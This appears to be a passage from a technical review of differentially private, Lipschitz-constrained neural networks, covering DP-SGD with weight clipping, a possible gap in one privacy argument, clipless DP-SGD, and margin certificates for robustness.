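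Private Lipschitz-constrained networks have advanced more slowly than non-private ones. For differential privacy, Brau and colleagues cite only the 2023 work of Béthune and colleagues, and they list no later certificates for private models. Barczewski and Ramon (2023) developed a related method in *DP-SGD with weight clipping* but tested only its accuracy. The method shrinks a layer's weights only when their norm exceeds a threshold, so training can add less noise when the weights are small. On seven tabular datasets, its accuracy was 0.7 to 5.6 points higher than that of DP-SGD, and they also report better results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A variant that fixed every layer's norm did worse than DP-SGD, so the accuracy lost to a Lipschitz constraint may depend on how strictly training enforces it.

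Barczewski and Ramon's privacy argument may have a gap. Their formula divides the gradients by the largest input norm that a layer receives in the current batch. If one added example doubled this maximum, it would halve every other example's scaled gradient, and a limit on each example's own gradient does not cover that change. A fixed public limit on the input norm, like the 10 in the two-layer example, avoids the problem, but Barczewski and Ramon attribute the lower accuracy of Béthune and colleagues' method to such a limit.

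### Why the certificate says little about clipping

The margin certificate comes from the constraint on the weights, so it would be just as valid if DP-SGD had trained the same network with clipping. Béthune and colleagues trained constrained networks this way, but they report only accuracy and privacy for them. Comparing the certified accuracy of constrained networks trained with and without clipping at the same ε would show whether removing clipping enlarges the radii.

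Clipless DP-SGD can be seen as DP-SGD with C large enough that no gradient is clipped. In the two-layer example, no gradient norm exceeds 20, so DP-SGD with C = 20 would never clip and would add the same noise as the clipless method. Lowering C from 20 to 1 would introduce clipping bias but reduce the noise twentyfold. An experiment that varied C on a constrained network could find the balance between bias and noise that gives the best certified accuracy. To separate the two effects, it would also need runs that change the clipping while keeping the noise fixed.

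The small radii on CIFAR-10 show that private networks can have weak certificates for reasons other than unfamiliar image noise, since the margin certificate is computed without adding noise to the image. Possible causes include privacy noise sized for the worst case, the small networks, the lack of augmentation and the constraint itself. Training the same constrained networks without privacy noise and certifying them at the same radii would show how much the privacy noise weakens the certificates.
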